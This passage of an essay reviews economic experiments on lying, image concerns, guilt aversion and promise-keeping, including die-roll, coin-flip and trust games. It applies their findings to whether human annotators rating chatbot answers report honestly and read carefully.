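A stronger dislike of lying itself therefore means fewer lies, with those that remain concentrated on the highest numbers. A stronger wish to look honest also means fewer lies, but spreads them over more numbers. If this wish is strong enough, any report except the lowest might be a lie. This could be worse for someone who has to be completely sure a report is true before acting on it. If people cared less about their image, they would lie more, but she would know which numbers to doubt.

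In *Lies in Disguise – A Theoretical Analysis of Cheating*, Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016) leave out the lying cost. In their model, a person minds how much money observers think she has taken by cheating, not how likely they think it is that she lied. Her utility is her payment minus *θ* times the amount observers would expect her to have overclaimed. Universal honesty cannot be an equilibrium because if observers believed every report, anyone could claim the maximum without arousing suspicion.

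The table compares the Zurich results with the shares these two models predict, using each paper's values for *θ* and the lying cost.

| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich students | 6% | 7% | 12% | 13% | 27% | 35% |
| Khalmetski and Sliwka | 5% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 23% | 36% |
| Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg | 2% | 5% | 11% | 18% | 27% | 38% |

Both come close, although one model assumes that people differ in how much they dislike lying and the other assumes that they are all alike and don't mind lying. Fries (2024), in *Signaling motives in lying games*, explains partial lying differently, by supposing that some lies carry more stigma than others. A good fit to one set of die reports is therefore weak evidence for any particular motive.

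The recorded draws are more informative. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg point out that when the observer can see the true outcome, discomfort in their model is simply proportional to the amount stolen. The ratio that fits the Zurich data is three, so each stolen franc would cause as much discomfort as losing three francs, and nobody would cheat. But some students in Nottingham took too many coins when the computer had recorded their draw. The model could account for them if some people care less than others about looking honest, but it would then lose much of its simplicity.

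### Whose opinion matters?

If people care how they look, they should lie more when nobody can connect them with their reports. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also tested this. Students took their francs from an envelope and sealed the rest in a second one. One group left the second envelope on the desk, where the experimenter could work out how much each student had taken. The other group dropped it into a box by the door, so that it couldn't be traced to them. The share who took all five francs was 29% in the first group and 33% in the second, a difference that chance could easily explain, and partial lying continued in both.

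Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi concluded that students cared little about the experimenter's opinion of them and were perhaps protecting their opinion of themselves. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg reply that a person can be her own audience, so she may avoid a claim that would look dishonest to an observer even when nobody is watching. This would reconcile the result with the reputation models, but it makes them harder to refute, since an imagined audience is present in every experiment. Other evidence on anonymity is mixed. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg cite an experiment by Conrads and Lotz in which people reported the results of four coin tosses, and more of them claimed the maximum when the reporting channel was more anonymous.

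Hao and Houser think people care more about appearing honest than being honest. In *Honest Lies*, they asked participants to forecast how likely each result of a die roll was, then roll the die and report the result. Participants earned more if the forecast matched the reported result. Someone who planned to lie could have forecast one number with near certainty and then reported it, but such a confident forecast about a fair die would have revealed the plan.

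Hao and Houser found that 95% of participants gave up money to appear honest, while only 44% showed an intrinsic preference for honesty. People who cheated did so as much as they could once they had made an innocent-looking forecast. Hao and Houser concluded that partial lying in other experiments has more to do with wanting to appear honest than with reluctance to lie fully.

Like Abeler's evidence, Hao and Houser's shows that both motives exist, but it differs on how common a dislike of lying is. The simple formula assumes that everyone dislikes lying equally, whereas their figures suggest that more than half of people have little or no dislike of it. The 95% figure probably overstates concern for appearances. To exploit the forecast, a participant had to plan her lie before rolling the die and understand a fairly complicated payment rule. Some people may have forecast equal chances simply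 because that is the right answer for a fair die.

### An opinion that nobody can check

The annotator who thinks B is better, but wants A to win because it sides with the tenant, can click A with little risk to her reputation. Suppose that 40 out of 100 annotators sincerely prefer A, and that another five prefer B but click A for private reasons. Then only 11% of the clicks on A are misreports, compared with a third of the heads reports in the coin example. Even that figure probably exaggerates the risk, because a company that sees a minority choosing A is more likely to attribute it to taste than to lying. Choosing B wouldn't put her above suspicion either, since a click on B might be a misreport by someone who sides with landlords.

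The wish to look honest should therefore do little to stop her, and her honesty will depend mostly on how much she dislikes lying. Even a slight dislike could outweigh the benefit to her, because one click among many thousands does so little to change the chatbot. But if Hao and Houser are right, many annotators have no such dislike.

Her aversion to lying may also be weaker in this job than in a laboratory. Abeler and colleagues warn that people in their experiments had to report a single number and knew whether it was true. Outside the laboratory, people can often convince themselves more easily that a false report is honest. She could tell herself that a chatbot ought to stand up for tenants, and that A is the better answer after all.

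If she might be suspected, she has reason to disguise what she is doing, just as someone might claim four francs instead of five. If the company asked how much better A was, she might say "slightly" even though "much" would help her cause more. If she wanted to skip the reading and knew that the company timed her, she might wait a minute before clicking.

Experience might make her bolder, as it seems to have done with participants in Zurich, but people who reported repeatedly in the pooled studies claimed less, so it's unclear how she would behave on her thousandth pair. A more promising approach for the company is to make misreports harder to explain away. For example, it could ask her which answer states the law on deposits correctly. Honest annotators who had read both answers would mostly say B, so a false claim that it was A would be easier to spot than a misreported preference.

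## The case that people avoid letting others down

An annotator who chooses between two answers without reading them makes no statement she knows to be false, and probably nobody will suspect her. A dislike of lying and a wish to look honest may therefore do little to make her read. But she might read both answers anyway because someone is counting on her. Economists call this motive guilt aversion, a reluctance to give others less than one thinks they expect.

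Unlike sympathy, which is concern for what others receive regardless of what they hoped for, guilt aversion is concern about the gap between what they receive and what they expected. A guilt-averse person may therefore treat two people differently just because one of them expects more.

### Putting a price on guilt

The usual model, known as simple guilt, comes from a 2007 paper by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg. Battigalli (2025), in *Trust and Guilt Aversion*, gives its basic form as

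utility = own money − *γ* × (what the other person expected − what she received)

The bracket counts as zero if she received at least what she expected. The weight *γ* is the decision-maker's sensitivity to guilt. If it is 0.5, he minds disappointing her by a dollar as much as losing 50 cents. He can't see what she expected, so he has to rely on a second-order belief, which is a belief about what another person believes or expects.

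Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) use tipping as an example in *Promises and Partnership*. Waiters in the United States generally expect 15%, which is $6 on a $40 bill. A diner who leaves nothing saves $6 and feels guilt worth 6*γ*, so he will tip if his *γ* is above 1. In a country where waiters expect nothing, the same diner can leave nothing and feel no guilt.

### A game with a hidden choice

Charness and Dufwenberg tested the idea on anonymously paired students in Santa Barbara. The first mover could choose "Out", which gave both players $5, or "In", which left the decision to the second mover. If the second mover chose "Don't", he got $14 and the first mover got nothing. If he chose "Roll", he got $10 and an experimenter rolled a die. The first mover then got $12 unless the die came up 1, in which case she got nothing.

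Rolling the die was worth $10 on average to the first mover. It also meant that if she received nothing, she could not tell whether the second mover had let her down or she had been unlucky. A company that receives an inaccurate rating has much the same difficulty telling whether the rater was careless or made an honest mistake.

Let *q* be the second mover's belief about how likely she thinks he is to roll. He then believes that she expects 10*q* dollars. If he chooses "Don't" she gets nothing, so he feels guilt worth 10*γq*. He will roll if

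14 − 10*γq* < 10, which means *γq* > 0.4.

| How likely he thinks she thinks "Roll" is (*q*) | Guilt from choosing "Don't" | He rolls if his *γ* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5*γ* | 1.60 |
| 50% | 5*γ* | 0.80 |
| 75% | 7.5*γ* | 0.53 |
| 100% | 10*γ* | 0.40 |

He can also infer her expectations from her decision to play. If she cares only about money, she will choose "In" only when she expects to earn more than the $5 she could have had for certain, so she must think he is more likely than not to roll. Battigalli points out that a second mover who reasons this way will roll whenever his *γ* is above 0.8.

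After everyone had chosen, Charness and Dufwenberg asked the first movers to guess what share of second movers had rolled. They asked the second movers to guess the average guess of the first movers who had chosen "In". They paid $5 for any guess within five percentage points of the correct answer. In some sessions the second mover could write the first mover a message before either of them chose.

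| | No messages | Second mover could write |
|---|---|---|
| First movers who chose "In" | 56% | 74% |
| Second movers who chose "Roll" | 44% | 67% |
| First movers' average guess of the share who rolled | 41% | 59% |
| Second movers' average guess of that guess | 46% | 64% |

As the guilt formula predicts, people who rolled thought the first movers expected more of them. Without messages, they put the first movers' average guess at 54%, while those who didn't roll put it at 40%. With messages, the figures were 73% and 45%. Charness and Dufwenberg found a significant difference in the same direction in all five versions of the experiment, including two where "Out" paid each player $7.

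Promises seem to have made the messages effective. In the two versions where second movers could write, 79% of the 48 who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of the 43 who wrote something else or nothing. Some broke their promises, including the student who wrote "Choose In and I will Roll You have my word" and then took the $14.

Charness and Dufwenberg argue that a promise raises the first mover's expectations, which makes breaking it more painful and therefore makes the promise believable. They prefer this explanation to a fixed dislike of lying, partly because a guilt-averse person can bluff at poker without discomfort, since nobody at the table expects the truth. A wish to impress the experimenters doesn't seem to explain the results. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repetition of the experiment, with results statistically indistinguishable from the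 originals.

### Which comes first, the belief or the choice?

The second movers stated their beliefs after they had made their choices. Someone who has decided to roll may assume that most people would do the same, and that first movers expect it. Psychologists call this tendency to assume others are like oneself the false consensus effect. If it explains the correlation, the choices produced the beliefs, and the correlation is not evidence of guilt. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged that they could not rule this out.

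*Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007; journal version 2010) asked each first mover what she expected and showed her answer to her partner before he chose, so he didn't have to guess. The first movers didn't know their partners would see their answers, so they had no reason to exaggerate them. The study used three different games and had 455 participants in Sweden and Norway.

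| Game | Pairs | Correlation between the partner's expectation and generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Divide 120 Swedish kronor (about $15) with a stranger | 84 | −0.08 |
| Return part of an investment that has grown fivefold | 88 | 0.09 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg's game | 44 | −0.07 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. In the third game, 61% of second movers rolled. Those who rolled had seen an average expectation of 42%, and those who didn't had seen 46%, so the gap that Charness and Dufwenberg found was absent. This is good evidence that false consensus produced much of the original correlation, although the samples are too small to rule out a weak effect of guilt.

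An average near zero could also hide people who react in opposite ways. Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2016), in *Public goods games and psychological utility*, describe an experiment by Khalmetski and others in which each participant divided money several times, knowing each time what the recipient expected. Overall, the amounts given did not correlate with the recipients' expectations. But among the participants who responded clearly to expectations, about 70% behaved as if they were avoiding guilt, and about 30% as if they enjoyed giving more than the recipient expected. The second group has less reason to be generous when the recipient already expects a lot, so the two groups' responses cancelled out.

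Dhami and colleagues then told participants how much their partner expected them to contribute to a common fund in a two-player game. Participants contributed more when their partner expected more, and guilt was the more important motive for 95% of those who responded clearly. This is weaker evidence for guilt aversion than it seems, because a partner who expects a large contribution may well be planning to make one herself, and some participants may have wanted to match it.

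### Promises bind people to whoever received them

Even if people respond to expectations, the effect of promises in Santa Barbara looks too large for the guilt formula. On average, second movers who promised to roll believed that first movers saw a 63% chance they would, compared with 55% among those who made no promise. Under the formula, this lowers the *γ* needed for rolling from about 0.73 to 0.63. For guilt alone to raise the share who rolled from 33% to 79%, nearly half of all participants would need a *γ* within that narrow range. Some of the difference in rolling probably arose because students who already planned to roll were more willing to promise it. But people may also dislike breaking a promise, whatever the other person expects.

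Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated these two motives by switching partners. He had 192 students in Jena play eight rounds of a similar game, each with a new partner. Each pair first exchanged messages, usually promising to roll, and then a computer chose which of them would decide. In half the pairs, it also replaced the other player with someone from another pair. The decider knew about the switch and could read the messages his new partner had received. The new partner didn't know, so if someone had promised her a roll, she still expected one.

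| Deciders who had promised to roll | How strongly they thought the partner expected it (0 to 1) | Share who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| Still paired with the person they had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| New partner, whom someone else had promised a roll | 0.76 | 54% |
| New partner, whom nobody had promised a roll | 0.62 | 52% |

Deciders rolled much less often for a new partner who was expecting a roll than for the person they had promised one. If they had wanted to avoid disappointing people, they should have rolled about as often for both. They also treated new partners almost the same whether or not someone had promised them a roll, although they knew that this affected what the partners expected. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own promises, and feel obliged to the particular person they promised.

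He adds that someone who breaks a promise may still feel guilty. He disagrees with Charness and Dufwenberg about whether the guilt comes from disappointing someone or from failing to do what one promised.

The debate has continued because nobody in the experiments of Ellingsen and colleagues had made a promise, and the deciders Vanberg switched to new partners had promised those partners nothing. Expectations might still matter when one person has made the other a promise. *Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2024) cites a study by Ederer and Stremitzer in which people were reluctant to disappoint the expectations of someone they had made a promise to. It also notes that Di Bartolomeo and colleagues found support for Vanberg's explanation in 2019 and for the rival explanation in 2023.

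### Expectations that seem unreasonable

*Guilt Aversion in (New) Games* (Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval, 2023) cites three studies in which people shared more when they thought the recipient expected a moderate amount than when they thought she expected very little or too much. This contradicts the basic formula, which implies that people could extract any amount of money from a guilt-averse person by expecting enough of it.

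Battigalli therefore suggests capping the expectations that count, for example at an equal share of the money. If someone dividing $12 gives $2 to a person who expected $4, he has let her down by $2. If she expected $10, he has let her down by only $4, because her expectation is capped at $6. The cap makes the formula more realistic, but it can't explain why Ellingsen and colleagues found no correlation. When they dropped the six people in Sweden whose partners had expected more than half, the correlation was still almost exactly zero.

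### Can guilt explain who lies?

Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg argued in their 2013 paper on deception that guilt aversion may also explain lying in the sender-receiver game. In the first of Gneezy's three versions, a lie earned the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1. These amounts were $1 and $10 in the second version, and $10 and $10 in the third. The receiver knew nothing about the payoffs, so what he expected to earn could not depend on which version he was in.

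Suppose every sender thinks the receiver expects $8. In the first version, a lie gives the receiver $5 instead of $6, so his disappointment rises from $2 to $3. The sender gains $1 by adding $1 of disappointment, and will lie if her *γ* is below 1. In the second version, a lie gives him $5 instead of $15. The truth would not have disappointed him, so the lie adds $3 of disappointment for the same gain, and she will lie only if her *γ* is below a third. In the third version, the lie also adds $3 of disappointment, but she gains $10 and will lie if her *γ* is below about 3.3.

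This account predicts the fewest lies in the second version and the most in the third, as Gneezy found. It also explains why raising both amounts to ten dollars led to more lying. The receiver lost ten times as much, but he had never expected most of that money, so losing it caused little extra disappointment.

The explanation depends on assumptions about what senders thought receivers expected. Gneezy's explanation and the two-type hypothesis of Hurkens and Kartik also fit the results, so we can't tell from the lying rates alone which is right.

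### Guilt in twenty countries

*Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study of guilt, used a broader meaning of the word. In the study, 7,978 people made decisions about money that affected an anonymous partner. Some knew what each option would do to the partner, while others could avoid finding out. According to *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt, not shame, motivates generosity* (Dolan, 2025), 60% made the generous choice when they had the information and 41% when they could avoid it. People who scored higher on a test of guilt-proneness responded more strongly to the information.

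Molho and colleagues also told some participants that other participants would see their choices under a pseudonym. This made hardly any difference, which suggests that people weren't being generous to impress strangers. Caviola and Faulmüller (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, argue instead that people mostly want to appear fair, sometimes even to themselves. They review studies in which people behaved less generously when nobody relevant could observe them and others expected less of them.

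The 20-country experiment shows that many people behave better when they can't avoid knowing whom they hurt. It doesn't test the guilt formula, because Molho and colleagues varied what participants knew about the consequences, not what they thought their partners expected. Sympathy would also explain why people were more generous when they knew the effects. Those who avoided the information may have been trying to avoid guilt, though some may not have bothered to look.

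### Guilt against fairness

People may also return another person's trust because they dislike unequal outcomes, a motive economists call inequality (or inequity) aversion. In most trust games it leads to the same choice as guilt, so Stringhi (2026) changed the payoffs to make the two motives conflict.

Stringhi had 128 participants at Bocconi University in Milan play eight rounds, each with a different partner. In the basic version, the first mover could stop the game, which gave both players €4, or trust the second mover. If the second mover then shared, both got €8. If he took the money, he got €11 and the first mover got nothing. The other version doubled the first mover's payoffs, to €8 for stopping the game and €16 if the second mover shared, and left the second mover's payoffs unchanged.

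A guilt-averse second mover should share more often in the second version, because a first mover who hopes for €16 will be more disappointed if he doesn't share. In the formula, the minimum *γ* needed for him to share falls by half if his belief about her expectations stays the same. A second mover who dislikes inequality, especially when he is worse off, should share less often, because sharing now leaves him with €8 less than her.

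| | Basic version | First mover's payoffs doubled |
|---|---|---|
| First movers who trusted | 34.4% | 14.1% |
| Second movers who shared | 44.1% | 20.3% |
| Second movers' guess of the share that first movers expected to share | 35% | 20% |

Sharing fell by more than half, as inequality aversion predicts. Second movers thought first movers expected a smaller share, 20% of €16 rather than 35% of €8, but this was slightly more money (€3.20 rather than €2.80), which makes it harder to attribute the fall to guilt. The gap was also there in the first round, before anyone could have learned from experience.

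Fairness outweighed guilt in this experiment, but some participants may have felt guilty and taken the money anyway. The balance between the two motives seems to depend on the game. Stringhi classified the 64 second movers by their behaviour and found that only one fitted guilt aversion, while nine fitted inequality aversion. Attanasi and colleagues found almost the reverse in a set of three-player games, where 26% of second movers behaved as if guilt-averse and fewer than 5% as if inequality-averse. But nothing the players did in those games could make their payoffs equal or change who was richest, so they had less opportunity to show inequality aversion.

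### Whose expectations does the annotator know?

The annotator reading the question about the landlord and the deposit can only guess what the tenant expects. He is hoping for correct advice from a chatbot. He probably doesn't know that annotators exist, so he can't be counting on her to read carefully. He may also expect chatbots to make mistakes, in which case one more would hardly disappoint him. The users of some future model, not the tenant, will suffer from her careless click.

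When a choice affects many people, the formula adds up their disappointments, each multiplied by her *γ* for that person. Suppose again that a careless click costs a million users $100 in total, and that all of them had expected to lose nothing. If her *γ* for each of these strangers is 0.001, her guilt is worth ten cents. If skipping the reading saves her a dollar's worth of time, she will skip it.

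She may feel differently about a team leader she knows by name who has told her he relies on her ratings. If her careless click costs him $4 in rechecking and her *γ* for him is 0.5, her guilt is worth $2, and she will read. She would feel this guilt even if he could never trace the error to her, whereas concern for her reputation would depend on his finding out. Morell (2014), in *The Short Arm of Guilt*, reports that guilt aversion is stronger between people who are socially closer. The team leader's pay needn't depend on her work either, because Attanasi and colleagues found that people responded to the expectations of a player who had nothing at stake.

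An annotator might feel less obligation to the company because it is wealthy. Stringhi (2024) gives the example of a large corporation whose profits dwarf its employees' pay. If employees are mainly guilt-averse, they should behave well because so much is at stake, but if they mainly dislike inequality, they are more likely to misbehave. His later results favour the second prediction, though they come from students comparing themselves with other students in the same experiment, while an annotator compares herself with a distant company.

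She may also have promised to do the work properly, but perhaps only by ticking a box when she signed up. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), participants could send only a ready-made promise or nothing, and they behaved much as if they could send no messages at all. A promise she wrote herself to the team leader might have more effect, as might a formal honesty oath. But Vanberg's results suggest that a promise to the team leader would bind her mainly to him. If the data company replaced him or moved her to another client's project, she might feel free of the promise even though the new people were relying on it.

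She could also avoid guilt by staying ignorant. In the University of Amsterdam's *Guilt makes us more prosocial* (2025), Shaul Shalvi, who co-wrote the 20-country study, says people behave more selfishly when they can ignore the harm they cause. If she doesn't read the answers, she won't learn that A gets the law wrong or have to think about the tenant who might rely on it.

Guilt towards a colleague can also make ratings less honest. Charness and Dufwenberg speculate that a guilt-averse referee might accept a borderline research paper to avoid letting down its authors, if they seem to expect acceptance. An evaluator who knows the engineers behind a new model, and knows they expect it to beat the old one, could be tempted to favour it for the same reason. Guilt would encourage her to be honest only if she believed they expected an honest verdict.

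## Who misreports, and whether honesty in experiments carries over to life

A dislike of lying, a wish to look honest and a fear of letting someone down can each keep an annotator honest, but some people feel these more strongly than others. A company that hires annotators would want to know how many people misreport when they can, what sort of people do it, and whether someone who cheats on a die roll in an experiment will also cheat at work.

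### How many people lie

The broadest evidence comes from Gerlach and colleagues, who pooled 44,050 decisions from more than 550 experiments. They included only experiments in which people reported once, anonymously, for real money and with no risk of punishment.

| Task | Estimated share who lied | Whom the estimate describes | Standardized report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 52% | People who rolled the worst outcome | 0.30 |
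| Sender-receiver game | 51% | All senders | 0.51 |
| Matrix task | 48% | People whose worksheets the experimenter could match to their claims | 0.17 |
| Coin flip | 30% | People who tossed the losing side | 0.31 |

The share may be low for coin flips because a coin, unlike a die, leaves no room for a small lie.

About as many people lie in the matrix task as in the die-roll task, but the liars in the matrix task take much less. In 91% of the matrix experiments nobody solved every puzzle, so claiming to have solved them all would have looked absurd, while anyone can roll the best number. People may also feel worse about exaggerating their ability than about exaggerating their luck.

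Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias in almost all their measures. Small studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking, which distorts the average. The usual statistical corrections lower the share of liars in coin flips and the amount of overclaiming in die-roll and matrix tasks, but raise the share of false messages in sender-receiver games. These corrections depend on guesses about unpublished studies, so the figures in the table are rough.

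### How half can lie and most of the money go unclaimed

In the 90 studies that Abeler and colleagues pooled, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. A group can give up that much even if half its members lie, which is the share found in die-roll tasks.

Suppose 60 people each roll a die and are paid $1 to $6 according to the number they report, and each number comes up ten times. Honest reports would pay $210 in total. If everyone claimed a 6, the total would be $360, so the group could gain at most $150 by lying. Now suppose five of the people who rolled a 1 claim a 6, five who rolled a 2 claim a 5, and everyone else tells the truth.

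Only five people reported a 1 where ten would be expected, so the estimated share of liars is 50%, but that estimate covers only people who rolled a 1. Across the whole group, only ten of 60 people lied. They gained $40, or 27% of the $150 the group could have gained by lying, and the group gave up the rest.

"Half of people lie" is therefore shorthand for something narrower, that about half of those with the most to gain lie.

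### Men, students and laboratories

Differences between groups of people are small. Gerlach and colleagues estimate that 42% of men and 38% of women lied. The share of liars was 0.28 percentage points lower for each additional year of age, or about 11 points lower among 60-year-olds than among 20-year-olds. The studies compared people of different ages at one time, so older people may have become more honest with age or may always have been more honest.

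These figures may not apply to the general population, because 77% of the experiments used university and college students and half the participants were 24 or younger. Economics students were about as honest as other participants, although some earlier studies had found them less honest. People who weren't students were also about as honest as students, except that they sent more false messages in sender-receiver games.

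The setting seems to matter more. The estimated share of liars was 49% in laboratories, 41% in experiments run online or by telephone, and 26% in the field, where people were going about their lives. The gap is partly because researchers often used coin flips in the field, and fewer people lie in coin flips. After Gerlach and colleagues adjusted for the task, the type of participant and the payoffs, the share of liars was still 15 percentage points lower in the field than in laboratories. The remaining difference between laboratories and online or telephone experiments could be due to chance. But the adjustment only accounts for recorded differences, and researchers did not assign participants to settings at random.

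The adjusted share of liars was 11 percentage points higher among workers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, than among students. Of all the groups in the analysis, these workers most resemble annotators, though they were reporting coin flips and dice rolls rather than doing their usual work.

### From Lithuania to Tanzania

Data companies hire annotators in many countries, so national differences could matter too. The analysis includes an experiment that Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz ran in 23 countries with the same die-roll task. The standardized report was 0.18 in Lithuania, 0.19 in Britain and Sweden, 0.20 in Germany, 0.56 in Morocco and 0.58 in Tanzania. Even the Tanzanian participants gave up about two-fifths of what they could have gained by lying.

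Only 71 people took part in Lithuania, so luck with the dice alone could move its score by about 0.16 in either direction. The order of countries with similar scores therefore means little, but the gap between Lithuania and Tanzania is too wide to be luck.

Participants rolled the die twice and had to report the first roll. Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *The science of honesty*, point out that in countries where rule-breaking is common, the reports looked much as they would if people had reported the better of their two rolls. Someone who always did that would score about 0.39 on average, close to the results in Turkey, Poland and Vietnam. So many people in countries with high scores may have reported the better roll rather than invented a number.

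The pattern also differs between tasks. A country's level of corruption predicted how its people reported die rolls in this experiment, but Gerlach and colleagues cite another multi-country study by Pascual-Ezama and others in which corruption did not predict how people reported coin flips.

### A coin tossed at home

Behaviour within one country can vary as much between two settings as it does between Lithuania and Tanzania in a single setting. For *Truth-telling* (Abeler, Becker and Falk, 2012), interviewers telephoned a random sample of 658 Germans at home and asked them to find a coin, toss it and say how it landed. Reporting tails paid €15 and reporting heads paid nothing. The interviewers couldn't see the coin, and laboratory results suggested that about 75% would report tails.

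55.6% reported heads, slightly more than the 50% expected from honest reporting. Some people must have tossed tails and turned down the money. They may have enjoyed proving to themselves that they weren't greedy, or they may not have wanted to give a stranger their address, although they could have taken the payment as a gift code over the phone. Another 94 people tossed a coin four times for €5 per reported tail, and their reports looked just like honest ones. Abeler, Becker and Falk found no robust link between a person's report and their sex, age, education or religion. We should expect this if nearly everyone told the truth, because the reports would then depend almost entirely on chance.

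In the results that Gerlach and colleagues list, the four-toss task scored −0.06 when people did it at home by telephone, but in a laboratory it scored 0.32 by telephone and 0.39 on a screen. Talking to an interviewer therefore can't be the main reason the Germans at home were honest. They may have differed from the people who sign up for laboratory experiments, who are mostly students. Or people may apply stricter rules to themselves at home, where nobody has invited them to play a game for money.

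Being away from the laboratory doesn't by itself make people honest, so an annotator who works from her own flat won't necessarily report honestly. In the experiment by Conrads and Lotz, people who reported their coin tosses by computer from outside the laboratory scored 0.43, a little higher than those inside it.

### Being honest and looking honest

An average can't show whether the same people are honest for the same reasons. In *Individual Preferences for Truth-Telling*, Schudy, Grundmann and Spantig (2024) developed the first paid test that measures a person's wish to be honest separately from their wish to look honest. According to their earlier summary, *Heterogeneity in Individual Preferences for Truth-Telling*, the test relies on what people intend to do, not on what they finally report, so nobody has to monitor the reports.

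Schudy and colleagues used these two measurements to sort people into types. The mix was fairly stable across samples, and the test predicted how people behaved in other situations where they could be dishonest. A two-minute survey version uses two hypothetical scenarios. It appeared in a large German household panel in 2023, according to SOEP's *Individual Preferences for Truth-Telling*.

A survey is unlikely to help a company hire only annotators who want to be honest, because applicants who mainly want to look honest have a strong reason to give the same answers. The difference matters because a wish to look honest does little to stop someone from misreporting a preference that nobody can check.

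In *Dishonesty*, Caliari and Soraperra measured how settled people's honesty is by letting participants decide in advance whether to have an opportunity to cheat. Half sought the opportunity and cheated. Another 40% didn't seek it and stayed honest when they were given it anyway. Only 5% would pay to avoid it, which suggests that few feared giving in to temptation.

This is evidence that most people know whether they will cheat, at least for a given prize. But many people changed their answers when Gibson and colleagues varied the cost of honesty. Personality research also treats honesty as partly a lasting trait. According to *Cheating to benefit others?* (2024), differences in dishonest behaviour correspond best to Honesty-Humility, one of six dimensions in a widely used model of personality.

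### Tickets in Lyon

If honesty is a lasting trait, people who cheat in an experiment should also cheat elsewhere. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2016), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, tested this on 279 public transport passengers in Lyon. Each privately rolled a die with three equally likely colours and earned nothing for reporting blue, €3 for yellow and €5 for red.

The passengers also played a game about an imaginary bus, in which they decided for each of seven destinations whether to buy a ticket, knowing that no inspector would come. At the end, the experimenters offered them a new ticket in exchange for a validated one, which showed who had paid for the real journey. Thirty-five of the passengers had just paid a fine when the experimenters recruited them.

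| Passengers | Number | Reported red (€5) | Reported blue (€0) | Imaginary trips without a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a validated ticket | 142 | 46% | 13% | 28% |
| Had no validated ticket | 102 | 64% | 6% | 45% |
| Had just paid a fine | 35 | 43% | 17% | 42% |

An honest group would report red a third of the time. Passengers with tickets reported it more often than that, and passengers without tickets exceeded a third by a much wider margin. The difference remained when Dai and colleagues accounted for age, income, attitudes to risk and other characteristics.

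The die report is a poor way to identify fare dodgers, though. Excluding passengers who had just paid a fine, 65 of the 130 who reported red had no ticket, as did 37 of the 114 who reported another colour. A passenger who reported red therefore had a 50% chance of being a fare dodger, compared with 42% for a passenger picked at random. The difference is small partly because many people who reported red really had rolled it.

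The passengers who had just paid a fine were about as honest as ticket holders with the die, but not in the imaginary bus game. The fine may have made them more careful for a while, or the result may be a coincidence, since there were only 35 of them.

Another small group, of 33 passengers, had no ticket but told the experimenters that they never travelled without one. On the die roll, which nobody could check, 64% of them reported red, the same share as among passengers who admitted dodging fares. In the bus game, where the experimenters could see every choice, they skipped the ticket on only 23% of trips, compared with 55% for the admitted fare dodgers. Dai and colleagues think they were protecting their image. An employer that tests workers only on things it can check would probably judge such people honest.

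### Overpayments, schools and prisons

Potters and Stoop had students play a game in which they could cheat undetected, and then paid some of them too much by bank transfer. They e-mailed each student the amount she had earned and asked if the payment had arrived. In *Do cheaters in the lab also cheat in the field?* (2016), they report a correlation of 0.31 between cheating in the game and keeping quiet about the extra money, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both kinds of honesty followed a bell curve, 60 out of every 100 people in the more honest half in the laboratory would also be in the more honest half outside the laboratory, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

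Other researchers have found similar links. Abeler and colleagues cite Cohn and Maréchal, who connected cheating in such a task with misconduct at school, and Hanna and Wang, who connected it with students' interest in government jobs in India. Dai and colleagues describe a study in which prisoners' coin reports correlated with their offences in prison.

But the link doesn't always appear. At the University of Essex, 249 people played a game designed to reveal individual cheating. A few days later, they told the experimenters how much they had earned and were paid that amount. More than half had cheated in the game, yet most claimed the right amount, and the cheaters were not significantly more likely than the others to overclaim. People may apply different rules when claiming payment for work already done than when playing a game, even when the money is the same.

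### Bankers and scientists

The same person may also be more or less honest depending on which part of her life she has in mind. In 2014 Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal asked employees of a large bank to report coin tosses for money. As Dai and colleagues recount, those first reminded of their profession were less honest than control groups. Cohn and his co-authors blamed the business culture of banking.

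Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment in 2019 with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, but did not find that the reminder made them less honest. The results may differ because what employees think is expected of them varies between banks.

Scientists show a similar variety. *The Truth-Telling of Truth-Seekers* (2024) describes two coin-toss experiments with more than 1,300 scientists. In the first, where most participants were European or North American, fewer overclaimed if they had been thinking about their profession. The second, which was worldwide, gave the same result for North Americans but the opposite for scientists in Southern Europe and East Asia. There is therefore no good reason to assume that reminding annotators of their profession would make them more or less honest, and many may not think of annotation as a profession.

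### Choosing annotators by a coin toss

Suppose a data company asks 100 applicants to toss a coin at home, pays those who report heads, and then rejects them. Fifty toss heads and report it truthfully. If 30% of the others lie, another 15 report heads. The company rejects 65 people, 50 of whom told the truth. It keeps the 35 who gave up the money by reporting tails, but future applicants will soon learn that reporting tails gets them the job. More tosses would better distinguish liars from lucky people, but applicants would still learn which reports get them hired.

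A correlation is more useful for comparing groups than for judging one applicant. If the company replaced people who cheat often in experiments with people who rarely do, it would probably get fewer misreports on average. But it couldn't use the correlation to predict how many, because a correlation depends on how people compare with one another, not on how much they cheat overall. If the company stopped checking work and every annotator skipped twice as many readings as before, careless feedback would double, but the correlation with their coin reports would stay the same.

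The correlation might also be weaker among annotators than among the passengers in Lyon. If the company has already dismissed its worst cheats, those who remain will differ less in honesty, and chance will account for a larger share of the differences in their work.

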